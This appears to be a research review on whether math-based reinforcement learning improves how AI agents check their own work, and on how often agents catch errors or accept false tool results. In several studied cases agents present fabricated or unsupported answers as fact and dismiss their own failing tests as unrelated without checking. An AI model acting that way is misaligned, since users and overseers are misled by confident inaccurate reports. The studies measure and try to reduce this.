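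Math training can also make tool use worse. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) studies tool hallucination, in which a model calls tools that don't exist or don't suit the request. It reports that reinforcement learning on math problems, with no tools involved, increased tool hallucination. Training a model to imitate examples of reasoning, or switching on a built-in reasoning mode, was also associated with more hallucination. Further tests suggested that the cause was reasoning itself, more than reinforcement learning or a general loss of obedience to instructions. An agent should check that it has the right tool before calling it, and math training apparently made failures to do so more common.

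### Larger gains from a raw starting point

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems for 100 updates, without a supervised stage. They then tested it on two benchmarks with tasks that require many actions: ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Both benchmarks have graders, but the agent can't consult them while it works.

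Two more copies also practised the puzzle games Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper during training. One received a reward only for the outcome of each game. The other received a reward for each move: +1 if a solver had identified it as one of the best available, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal move.

| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial credit | WebShop full success |
|---|---|---|---|
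| None | 1.34% | 8.33% | 0.93% |
| Math | 11.64% | 21.79% | 0.47% |
| Math and games, outcome reward | 11.04% | 32.76% | 0.60% |
| Math and games, reward for each move | 16.12% | 42.01% | 1.33% |

Math training alone raised a raw base model's success on ALFWorld by 10 points, but some of that gain probably came from learning to answer in a usable form rather than from real transfer to agent work. Raw base models often fail because they don't answer in a usable form. This one scored only 7.0% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, and math training raised its score to 35.5%. The supervised models in the BFCL experiments had already learned to follow a format, so math training could not help them in this way.

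The WebShop results are another reason not to credit the gain to checking. Math training more than doubled the partial credit, which a model earns for buying something close to the request, while full success stayed below 1%. If the agent had learned to compare the product with the request before buying, some of the near misses should have become full successes. But the agent may have been unable to find the right product, and a check would then have revealed the problem without solving it. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure checking, so their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

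The same caution applies to a large gain on a planning test. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math with GRPO. Its score on ACPBench, a set of written questions about planning, rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Copies trained to imitate a larger model's math solutions scored 68.6 and 69.3.

On other benchmarks, the two methods had very different effects. On LiveCodeBench, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9 and 23.5. On IFEval, reinforcement learning left the score near 70, while imitation lowered it to about 42. The two methods still gave nearly the same planning score, so the improvement in planning may come from something simple they share, such as learning to answer in the expected format.

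ACPBench also dominates the measure of transfer that Huan and colleagues propose. Their Transferability Index averages the relative gains, (score after − score before) / score before, within each group of benchmarks, then divides the non-math group's average by the math average and multiplies by 100. They report an index of 79.6 for transfer from math to other reasoning under reinforcement learning. Because the ACPBench score started so low, that benchmark supplies about 87% of the total relative gain across the four benchmarks in the other reasoning group. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15.

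Huan and colleagues offer good evidence that reinforcement learning on math disturbs a model's other abilities less than imitation learning does. The model's word probabilities and internal representations both changed much less under reinforcement learning. This fits the results of Shang and colleagues, whose model kept most of its tool-use skill through math training. But this evidence is about keeping abilities rather than improving them, and a written planning test doesn't require an agent to find out whether a plan worked.

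### When no program can score the result

Vague success criteria were one reason to doubt transfer, and *Where and What to Reward?* measured how much math rewards help when success criteria are vague. The study trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and tested them partly on open-ended conversation. No program can grade those responses, so another language model compared them.

On AlpacaEval 2, one of these tests, the untrained model had a win rate of 4.3%. Training on math with a rule-based grader raised this to 29.9%, a considerable improvement in conversation. Training on chat prompts, with rewards from a model of human preferences, raised it to 61.2%. A model from an earlier project, trained on 46 times as many automatically graded questions from many subjects, still reached only 30.3%.

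The chat-trained copy also scored 79.2% on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, almost matching the math-trained copy's 79.8%. The untrained model scored 71.6%. The chat-trained copy's training never used a reference answer, so most of the improvement in math didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. A rise in math scores after RLVR therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a new way of checking.

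The researchers ran these single-response tests with the models' extended reasoning mode switched off. The results are evidence that math rewards help less when success is hard to define, but they don't cover the other difficulties of agent work, such as finding evidence in an environment or having to use an action to check something.

### Practice at other kinds of agent work

Training on agent tasks can change how an agent checks its work in a different field. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, files and browsers. A program graded the final state of the agent's files, but the agent didn't see the grade while working. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

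The researchers then tested the model on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in software repositories. Over 731 tasks, the share of runs in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The agent ran tests more often in a field absent from its training, but it had trained on agent tasks rather than math problems.

An example from another benchmark shows how checking could help. In a task analyzing an online experiment, the original model calculated a conversion rate by dividing clicks by store views, which produced rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided store views by clicks. Mehta and colleagues classify this improvement as choosing the right goal, but a quick look at the output could also have caught the original error, since this kind of conversion rate can't exceed 100%.

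Testing increased more than the number of solved tasks did, and it may not have caused that improvement. The trained agent also wrote much smaller changes, averaging 112 added lines instead of 416, and spent less effort looking up the same information again. Any of these differences could have helped it solve more tasks. Mehta and colleagues didn't report how many wrong solutions the tests exposed, so it's unclear whether the detection rate rose.

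The cause of the new testing habit is also uncertain. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6. The agent may have picked up careful habits from those trajectories, but the researchers didn't test the two stages separately. The reward also included a small bonus for up to six tool calls on tasks that the agent was mostly failing. This bonus seems unlikely to explain a doubling in testing, because the original model already made about 26 calls per task on SWE-Bench Pro just to look things up.

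Even training on one kind of agent work may not improve performance on another. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with outcome rewards on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Its success rate rose from 26.1% to 34.8% on new airline tasks but fell from 20.2% to 13.5% on telecom tasks, which weren't part of its training. When they instead rewarded each action for matching a stronger model's choice, telecom success rose slightly, from 20.2% to 22.5%, but the share of telecom tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts still fell, from 7.0% to 4.4%.

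Mehta and colleagues may have found better transfer because they used a larger model and a broader set of tasks. But they trained only one model and had no copy trained on math alone, so their result doesn't show whether math training would have produced less testing.

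## How often do agents catch their own errors before they submit?

Luo and colleagues found that agents working in a command-line terminal check nearly all of their first complete solutions, but the checks expose only about 61% of the wrong ones. When a check finds no error, the solution is about as likely to be wrong as right. The study looked at fully trained models, so we can't tell from its results whether the habit of checking came from math and code.

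### Grading the first complete attempt

Luo and colleagues ran ten models, ranging from Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model tried every task three times. They used the replay procedure introduced earlier, in which each task's official grader scores the first candidate (y) and the finished work (y-final), and language-model judges label the result of the agent's own check (z). The agent never sees the grader's verdict. Three judges read each trajectory without seeing the grade, and they found a candidate in 96% of trajectories. Their label covers only the agent's first round of checks, which ends when the agent changes something in response. About 98% of the replays gave a valid score.

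In one task, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof, in the proof language Coq, that n + m = m + n. It filled the two gaps in the file, producing a candidate that the replay showed was wrong. It then ran the Coq compiler, which reported an error on line 13. The model corrected the faulty step and recompiled the file successfully, so the case counts as an error detected and repaired.

The table gives the averages across the ten models.

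| Measure | Definition | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks started | Pr(check, given a candidate) | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Checks with a usable result | Pr(z is not "unresolved", given a check) | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Detection rate | Pr(z = error, given y = 0) | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error signals that are right | Pr(y = 0, given z = error) | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
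| Right candidates that pass | Pr(z = no error, given y = 1) | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Pass reliability | Pr(y = 1, given z = no error) | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair rate | Pr(y-final = 1, given y = 0 and z = error) | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

If a check finds an error, the candidate is almost certainly wrong. A pass is much weaker evidence that it is right. Agents fix only about half of the errors they find.

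These figures rely on labels from judges whose accuracy ranged from 77% to 87% on 20 trajectories that people had reviewed by hand. Taking the majority vote of three judges probably removes some mistakes, but differences of a few points between models may not mean much.

### Why the same check can be worth more to a better agent

On average, 31.93% of first candidates were correct. The middle column below applies the average rates to 100 first candidates from a hypothetical agent, 32 of them correct. The last column shows the same checker with 80 correct first candidates out of 100. No single model has all of these average rates, and the example counts the few unresolved checks on wrong candidates as misses.

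| | 32 right at first | 80 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates | 68 | 20 |
| Errors found | 42 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 26 | 8 |
| Right candidates that pass | 29 | 72 |
| Share of passes that are right | 29 of 55 (53%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |

A candidate that passes the agent's own check is right slightly more than half the time for the first agent and nine times out of ten for the second. Pass reliability is a·p / (a·p + (1 − d)(1 − p)), where p is the share of candidates that are right at first, d is the detection rate, and a is the share of right candidates that pass.

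The real models show the same effect. Qwen3.5-9B got 12% of its first candidates right and had a pass reliability of 30%, compared with 49% and 64% for GPT-5.5. But Qwen3.5-9B's checks detected 70% of its errors, while GPT-5.5's detected 50%. The small model's errors may be easier to find, so its higher detection rate doesn't mean it is the better checker.

Repair rates showed the opposite pattern, with GPT-5.5 fixing 75% of the errors its first checks exposed and Qwen3.5-9B fixing 24%. Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy correlated at 0.98, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that recovery matters a great deal. Some of that correlation is automatic, because every repaired error adds to final accuracy. A model that programs well is also likely to do well on both measures.

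### Errors that the first check misses

The detection rate covers only the first round of checks, so it understates how many errors agents catch before they submit. GPT-5.5's published figures give a rough idea of the difference. Its first candidates were right 49.2% of the time. Its first checks exposed 49.6% of the wrong ones, and it repaired 75.5% of those. These repairs add 19 points, which would bring accuracy to about 68%, but its final accuracy was 78.7%. Most of the extra ten points must come from wrong candidates that passed the first round of checks and were fixed later.

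On this estimate, GPT-5.5 either exposed or later fixed about 70% of its wrong candidates. The gap between predicted and actual final accuracy is about 17 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the lowest detection rate, and close to zero for Qwen3.5-9B. The stronger models may keep testing after a quick first check finds nothing, or they may remove errors by accident while improving the work for some other reason. The published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

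In another respect, the detection rate can overstate how often agents notice their errors. The judges had to label a check "error" whenever its output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first failed to notice. For example, if an agent printed a file with the wrong column order, missed the mistake and carried on, this would still count as detection. Some of the errors counted as detected but not repaired may therefore be ones the agent never noticed.

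Across all ten models, accuracy rose from 32% at the first candidate to 57% at the end, so much of the agents' success evidently comes from work done after they could have submitted. However, the first candidate is often a draft that no one would expect an agent to submit, because the judges counted a program as a candidate as soon as it attempted the whole task, even if the agent had never run it and later called it preliminary.

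### How far the scaffold prompts the checking

Luo and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the checking rate of 99.53% reflects the models' own choice to check, not instructions from the scaffold. Their scaffold, Terminus-2, gives the model a single terminal, and on each turn the model writes an analysis, a plan and some commands. The base prompt doesn't tell the model to verify its solution, run tests or inspect its files before finishing, and no separate module runs checks. Luo and colleagues accept that another scaffold might change how often models check and in what form.

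That reading is reasonable, but some of the checks counted as the agents' own may have been prompted. The judges' instructions exclude "confirmation prompts by themselves" from what counts as a check, which suggests that agents may have been asked to confirm that they were finished. The appendix doesn't discuss such requests. If an agent first checked its work after such a request, the check would apparently still count as the agent's own.

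The broad definition of a check probably matters more. Listing a directory to see that a file exists counts, and so does running a new program for the first time. The Coq task told the agent to compile its proof, so the command that exposed the error was one it had to run anyway. A rate near 100% shows that agents almost always look at their work in some way before they stop, but not that they do more testing than the task requires.

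### The last test before moving on

Agents' final tests seem to be even weaker evidence than their first checks. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 tasks. In each task, the agent builds one software feature in 2 to 10 stages, receiving one specification at a time and extending its own earlier code. The evaluator scores every stage with hidden tests but doesn't tell the agent the result or undo a failed stage.

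About 74% of stages ended with the agent's own last test passing. Of these, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of the stages where its own last test had passed and in 68.4% of all its stages, so a pass on its own test was almost no help in predicting whether it would pass the hidden ones.

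The agents' success on the previous stage was far more informative:

| | Previous stage passed | Previous stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| All stages that pass the new-behavior tests | 70.2% | 22.6% |
| Stages that pass them, if the agent's last test passed | 71.3% | 24.5% |

As in the 100-candidate example, a pass was a much more reliable sign of success when the work was likely to be right anyway. The pass itself raised the chance of success by only one or two points, but in the terminal study, a pass on the first check went with a rise in the success rate from 32% to about 52%. This is probably because an agent has usually fixed the errors its tests can expose by the time it runs its last test, so the remaining errors are mostly ones its tests can't detect. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another study of coding agents, found that 59% of wrong submissions followed a clean local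 test run.

In *FeatureArc*, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, and even the best agent missed it in 90.2%. These miss rates are much higher than the 39% in the terminal study, partly because the errors in *FeatureArc* had already survived the agent's checks once, and the next request gave the agent no reason to look back. When agents did notice an error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 stages. Agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, made only slightly more tool calls after a failed stage than after a successful one, which fits the finding that they were mostly unaware of the failure.

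Agents also dismissed failures that their own tests had exposed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, they called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. They could have checked this by running the same test once on the stage's starting code, but they did so only 23 times. Many of these explanations may still have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests for new behavior.

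Language models also labeled what agents noticed and how they explained failures. One of the three judges, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested, and it had the lowest rate of missed errors. It comes from Tencent, where most of the researchers work. In a blind review, however, Wang agreed with the judges on 56 of 60 stages about whether the agent had noticed an earlier error.

### How much different agents check

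Terminal agents nearly always run some check, but models differ widely in how often they run a particular useful one. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) asked six models to build a task-management service from a specification, 15 times each. The agents could write files and run commands, and Canedo recorded whether they ran their demonstration script before finishing. A language model scored the code from 1 to 10, but the agents didn't see the scores.

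| Model | Trials in which it ran the demo | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.35 |

These rates are consistent with the near-universal checking in the terminal study. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its demo, but it ran the TypeScript compiler about twice per trial, which Luo and colleagues would have counted as a check. The compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together, but an agent has to run the program to see what it does.

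Canedo treats the demo rate as a good proxy for a model's capability. Its correlation with the quality scores is about 0.78, but with only six models, that figure depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and drops to about 0.53 without it. Haiku ran its demo more often than GPT-5 but scored lower. Sonnet also judged all the code, including its own, although GPT-5 re-scored 30 trials as a second judge and the results showed no sign that either judge favored its maker's models.

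Two strong agents can also differ considerably in how much they check their work before they stop, even on tasks they both solve. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three software tasks, using the same scaffold. Both models passed the hidden tests for each task in all five runs. On one of the tasks, Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions and 9.2 test runs, while Sol averaged 20.2 and 3.6. In the runs shown, Opus 5 made its last edit, ran the relevant test, ran the full test suite and then reviewed its changed files, while Sol ran one relevant test and stopped.

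Badertdinov and Golubev picked these tasks to illustrate a contrast, so the tasks are weak evidence of how large it usually is. Sol also looks less careless when testing is measured as a share of actions, since tests made up about 18% of its actions on that task and 13% of Opus 5's. Both models succeeded every time, so Opus 5's extra tests didn't improve its grade. They might still have been sensible, because Opus 5 couldn't know that its work was already right.

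The contrast does fit a broader pattern in their data, which covers more than 143,000 trajectories. They compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of working style, such as the number of test runs. When they compared two halves of a single agent's runs, the halves differed that much only 6.4% of the time. The solve rate alone is therefore not enough to tell how much an agent checks its work.

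More reasoning led Claude Opus 4.8 to reread its own edits much more often, but did not clearly lead it to gather more evidence by running tests. Badertdinov and Golubev ran the model at different effort settings, which control how much it reasons. From the lowest to the highest setting they report, the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The number of test runs per task went from 4.7 to 5.4, a difference well within chance. The extra rereading resembles the kind that math rewards can reinforce.

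### Does more checking go with more success?

Agents that write more tests don't reliably solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) counted how often six models wrote new test files while trying to fix 500 software problems, and used hidden tests to check whether each problem was solved.

| Model | Problems for which it wrote a test file | Problems solved |
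|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved more problems than three models that nearly always wrote one. This is only a correlation. GPT-5.2 may write better code to begin with, and it could still check its work with the project's existing tests or with short commands that leave no test file. The number of test files is also a poor measure of their quality. Among the five models that wrote enough of them to study, the files contained more statements that print a value for the agent to read than statements that compare a value with the expected one.

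Comparing solved and unsolved problems is also misleading. In attempts that included new test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times on problems they failed to solve and 4.82 times on problems they solved. Hard problems produce more failing tests and more attempts at repair, so the extra testing probably didn't cause the failures.

Chen and colleagues came closer to an experiment by changing the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. The instructions changed behavior a lot, especially for GPT-5.2, which went from writing no test file to writing at least one on 93.2% of the problems. The number of problems solved changed much less, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 problems under both prompts, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer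 when told to write tests. When told to write none, Kimi solved 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer.

The results are compatible with a modest benefit from testing. Both models that were told not to write new test files did slightly worse, and the 95% interval for Kimi's change runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Kimi also used 49% fewer input tokens, so a developer might accept a small loss for the savings. Each model had only one run per problem under each prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of the scaffold or a different provider, so the prompt may not explain every change. The ban covered only new test files and scripts, and agents could still run the project's own tests, so the comparison measures the value of writing new tests, not of checking in general.

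## Do agents notice when a tool returns something false?

Agents usually react when a tool reports an error, but they often accept a false result when the tool reports no error. This limits how well they can check their own work, because they see their environment only through tools. For example, a database query can expose a mistake about a refund only if it returns what the database holds. In these experiments, the evaluator has the right answer and the agent never sees the grade.

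### The right amount with the wrong store

When a tool call fails openly, the agent gets an error message such as "permission denied". In a silent tool error, the call appears to succeed but returns false, incomplete or misleading information. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) describe an agent that has to find the store with the highest revenue. Its query runs correctly, and the source table shows $450,000 for Store B. Before the result reaches the agent, a layer of software swaps the store names, so the agent reads that Store A earned $450,000.

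The amount is plausible, and even correct, so no test of the number alone can expose the error. The agent needs evidence that links the amount to a store, and it could get this in several ways:

- It can return to the raw data, by printing the table's rows and reading the name next to the amount.
- It can consult a second source, such as accounts that each store files separately.
- It can apply a consistency rule, which compares results that have to agree. If a separate query for Store A's revenue returns $310,000, one of the two results must be false.

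All of these can fail. Rows that pass through the same faulty software may have the same wrong name, and a violated consistency rule shows that something is wrong but not what the right answer is.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) first described the problem for language models in *Tools Fail*. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result that they had altered by changing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign. The models did far worse than they had without a calculator, because they tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. *RITE* (2026), a later test of shopping agents, takes its definition of a silent error from *Tools Fail*.

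In that experiment, telling GPT-3.5 in the prompt that the tool could be wrong and asking it to verify the tool's output raised its accuracy from 46% to 81% with step-by-step reasoning. But these models could check the calculator by doing the sum themselves, whereas an agent can't work out a store's revenue by reasoning alone.

### How common silent errors are in real tools

Audits have found many silent errors in the databases that scientific agents use. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*. They used a language model to find suspected faults, tested these through an agent, and reviewed 198 test cases on 15 tools by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures, including 52 in the databases' own APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that makes an API available to an agent. The most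 common problem was missing data or fields.

Because the tests targeted suspected faults, these figures don't show how often an ordinary call goes wrong. The definition is also broad enough to include features that a database offers on its website but not through its API.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with requests containing plausible mistakes. Eleven responded to at least one of these requests with a success status and a wrong or incomplete result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which was up to 691 times too large. An agent could easily misname a filter, especially if the API's documentation is slightly out of date.

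Silent errors may still be rare in ordinary use. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an automatic detector that flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. The flagged responses were concentrated in 54 of the tools. If they had been spread evenly, an agent that made 50 calls per task would meet at least one in about a third of its tasks. The true error rate could be lower, because some flags may be false alarms, or higher, because the detector misses many errors. In a separate test with planted faults, it caught 25 of 30 in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

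### Error messages and wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults that don't, on the same tasks. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, while software introduced one fault per run. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent. A language-model judge, which was not told whether there was a fault, then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

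Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an error message and 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so in some of the 58.8% they probably weren't reacting to the wrong value. They reacted at nearly the same rate to all three kinds of error message, although each kind calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of what a tool returns.

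Tao and Yin measured how often agents looked for fresh evidence after a tool returned a false result. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, alters what the tool returns but leaves the source table intact, so the agent can always go back to it. When the false result was a wrongly scaled total or a wrong name in a ranking, agents gathered relevant new evidence in only about a fifth of the runs, averaged over nine combinations of model and scaffold. Luo and colleagues found that terminal agents almost always checked, but those agents were checking their own work, often just by running it. An agent that has received an answer from a tool may see nothing left to check.

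False tool results lowered a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks from 99% to 67% in one scaffold, from 98% to 59% in another and from 92% to 66% in a third.

### Confident answers from partial data

Agents sometimes give a confident wrong answer after an obvious tool failure, but they do so much more often when a tool returns incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with a real file system, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine kinds of fault, and every task had another way to reach the right answer. Another language model compared each final answer with the known correct one. A run counted as an "honest failure" if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

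| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All 2,100 runs with a fault | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

"Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a file, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. The agent invented nothing, but its answer would mislead a user just as much as an invented one. The label also covers ordinary mistakes unrelated to the fault.

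The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs where the tool was set to return partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs where it denied access. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial, which is good evidence that plausible content causes much of the problem.

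Kaynar and colleagues attribute fabrication to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first sees it and bases its answer on it. Their data are evidence against one alternative explanation, that agents make up answers after many failed attempts. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once.

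The evidence is weaker that most fabrication comes from agents accepting bad data without checking it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. About 154 of those 554 runs (27.8%) ended in fabrication, which is less than half of the roughly 363 fabricated answers across all runs with a fault. Many of the other fabricated answers followed faults that produced an error message. Agents that didn't repeat a call may also have checked the data in some other way.

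Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch such answers. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the agent once an error has appeared. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the values in it appear in any tool output and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. If the answer fails, the agent gets one chance to revise it. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

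The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Truncated data comes with no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Its recalculation couldn't help either, because a total computed from half the rows agrees with that half. To catch a fault, a consistency rule has to use evidence that the fault hasn't affected.

### Telling agents to verify

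Telling agents to verify tool results has had mixed effects, and some of the apparent benefit comes from giving them a second attempt. Tao and Yin tested this on 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They altered only one tool result per task, so a later call could return the correct result.

| Procedure | Success with one false result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two independent attempts, using the second answer | 100% |
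| Second attempt asked to verify the first answer | 90% |
| Second attempt asked to verify, with a checklist of common errors | 97% |

A plain second attempt did at least as well as a request to verify, possibly because the second attempt could read the table again and get a true result. An agent that sees the first answer may instead anchor on it, but the automatic scores probably exaggerate this effect because the grader evidently rejected some correct answers. When people graded 20 of the tasks by hand, the success rate of the plain request to verify rose from 80% to 100%, equal to that of two independent attempts.

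In a separate controlled test, the accuracy of an agent's second attempt depended much more on the data it received than on whether the agent started afresh or reviewed its earlier work. On 24 tasks from public tables, Tao and Yin gave agents either true or false data after a false start. With true data, fresh attempts were right in 48 of 48 runs and reviews in 47 of 48. When the false data covered every field the agent needed, neither approach was right in any of its 48 runs. In another experiment, later tool calls could also return false results, and agents adopted the wrong answer after a check in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned altered data.

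Checking with a different tool might provide independent evidence, which repeating the same call can't do. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in cloud services that has to test each property in two different ways before reaching a conclusion. When one monitoring tool silently returned nothing, the system solved 50.0% of tasks, compared with 27.3% for an ordinary agent. But it also did better when all the tools worked, solving 43.8% compared with 28.0%. Abuzakuk and colleagues credit most of that gain to dividing the work between two agents, so testing each property a second way may explain only a small part of the system's advantage.

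Agents can fail to check tool results even in math, where the habit of checking should be strongest. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 math problems and altered one tool result per problem. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Sonnet 5. When the scaffold made the agents reconsider their answer before submitting, both returned to 100%. When it only offered them a verification tool, accuracy stayed near 80%. The agents called one such tool in 7 of 54 runs with an altered result and the other in 19 of 55.

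This suggests the agents could find the error but often didn't look. However, the problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and only one call returned a false result. In 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory review, the agent repeated the same call and received the right value.

Results from other prompts fit the idea that asking a model to verify a result helps most when it has evidence to compare the result with. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and their detection rate for wrong values hardly changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data honestly and never invent values. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when agents met permission errors but stayed at about 40% when they received partial data, perhaps because agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

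Verification prompts worked better in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), where they made 14 models less likely to adopt false results from a web search, another language model or a code executor. The models could often compare the tool's result with their own knowledge. Without such a prompt, they adopted plausible false search results 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching.

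### Noticing a problem and reporting the answer anyway

An agent that gives a false answer may have missed the problem, or noticed it and answered anyway. Dip and colleagues separated these possibilities by detecting the problem for the agents. The agents had to count how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. The server reported success but returned the same wrong number every time, so repeating the query couldn't help, and the agents couldn't read the records to check the count.

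A consistency rule could catch an API that ignores a filter. Suppose 120 records date from 2020, and 30 of those describe human samples. The API should count 30 human and 90 non-human records, which add up to 120. If it ignores the human filter, both queries return 120 and the sum is 240. The scaffold can run the extra query and detect the fault without knowing the right answer.

Dip and colleagues had the scaffold warn the agent when this test failed. In another version, the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined". The table shows what share of the runs with a fault ended in a wrong count.

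| Model | No warning | Warning | Warning, with permission to say "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

The warning alone did little to change the open models' answers. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, however, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. In most of the wrong answers, therefore, the models had detected the problem but did not act on it. When the prompt allowed another answer, the rate of wrong answers fell by 52 percentage points.

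Allowing open models to abstain didn't help when they received no warning. They still gave wrong counts in 73.3% of runs because they couldn't tell which results to doubt. An agent on this task needs both evidence that the result is false and an acceptable alternative to reporting it.

The agents may be partly excused because they had no alternative. The task asked for a number, so an agent that gave one despite the warning may have been following its instructions. The habit is also consistent with the simple RLVR reward, which favors a guess over an admission of failure. But Dip and colleagues trained none of the models in this comparison, so they can't show that such a reward caused the habit.

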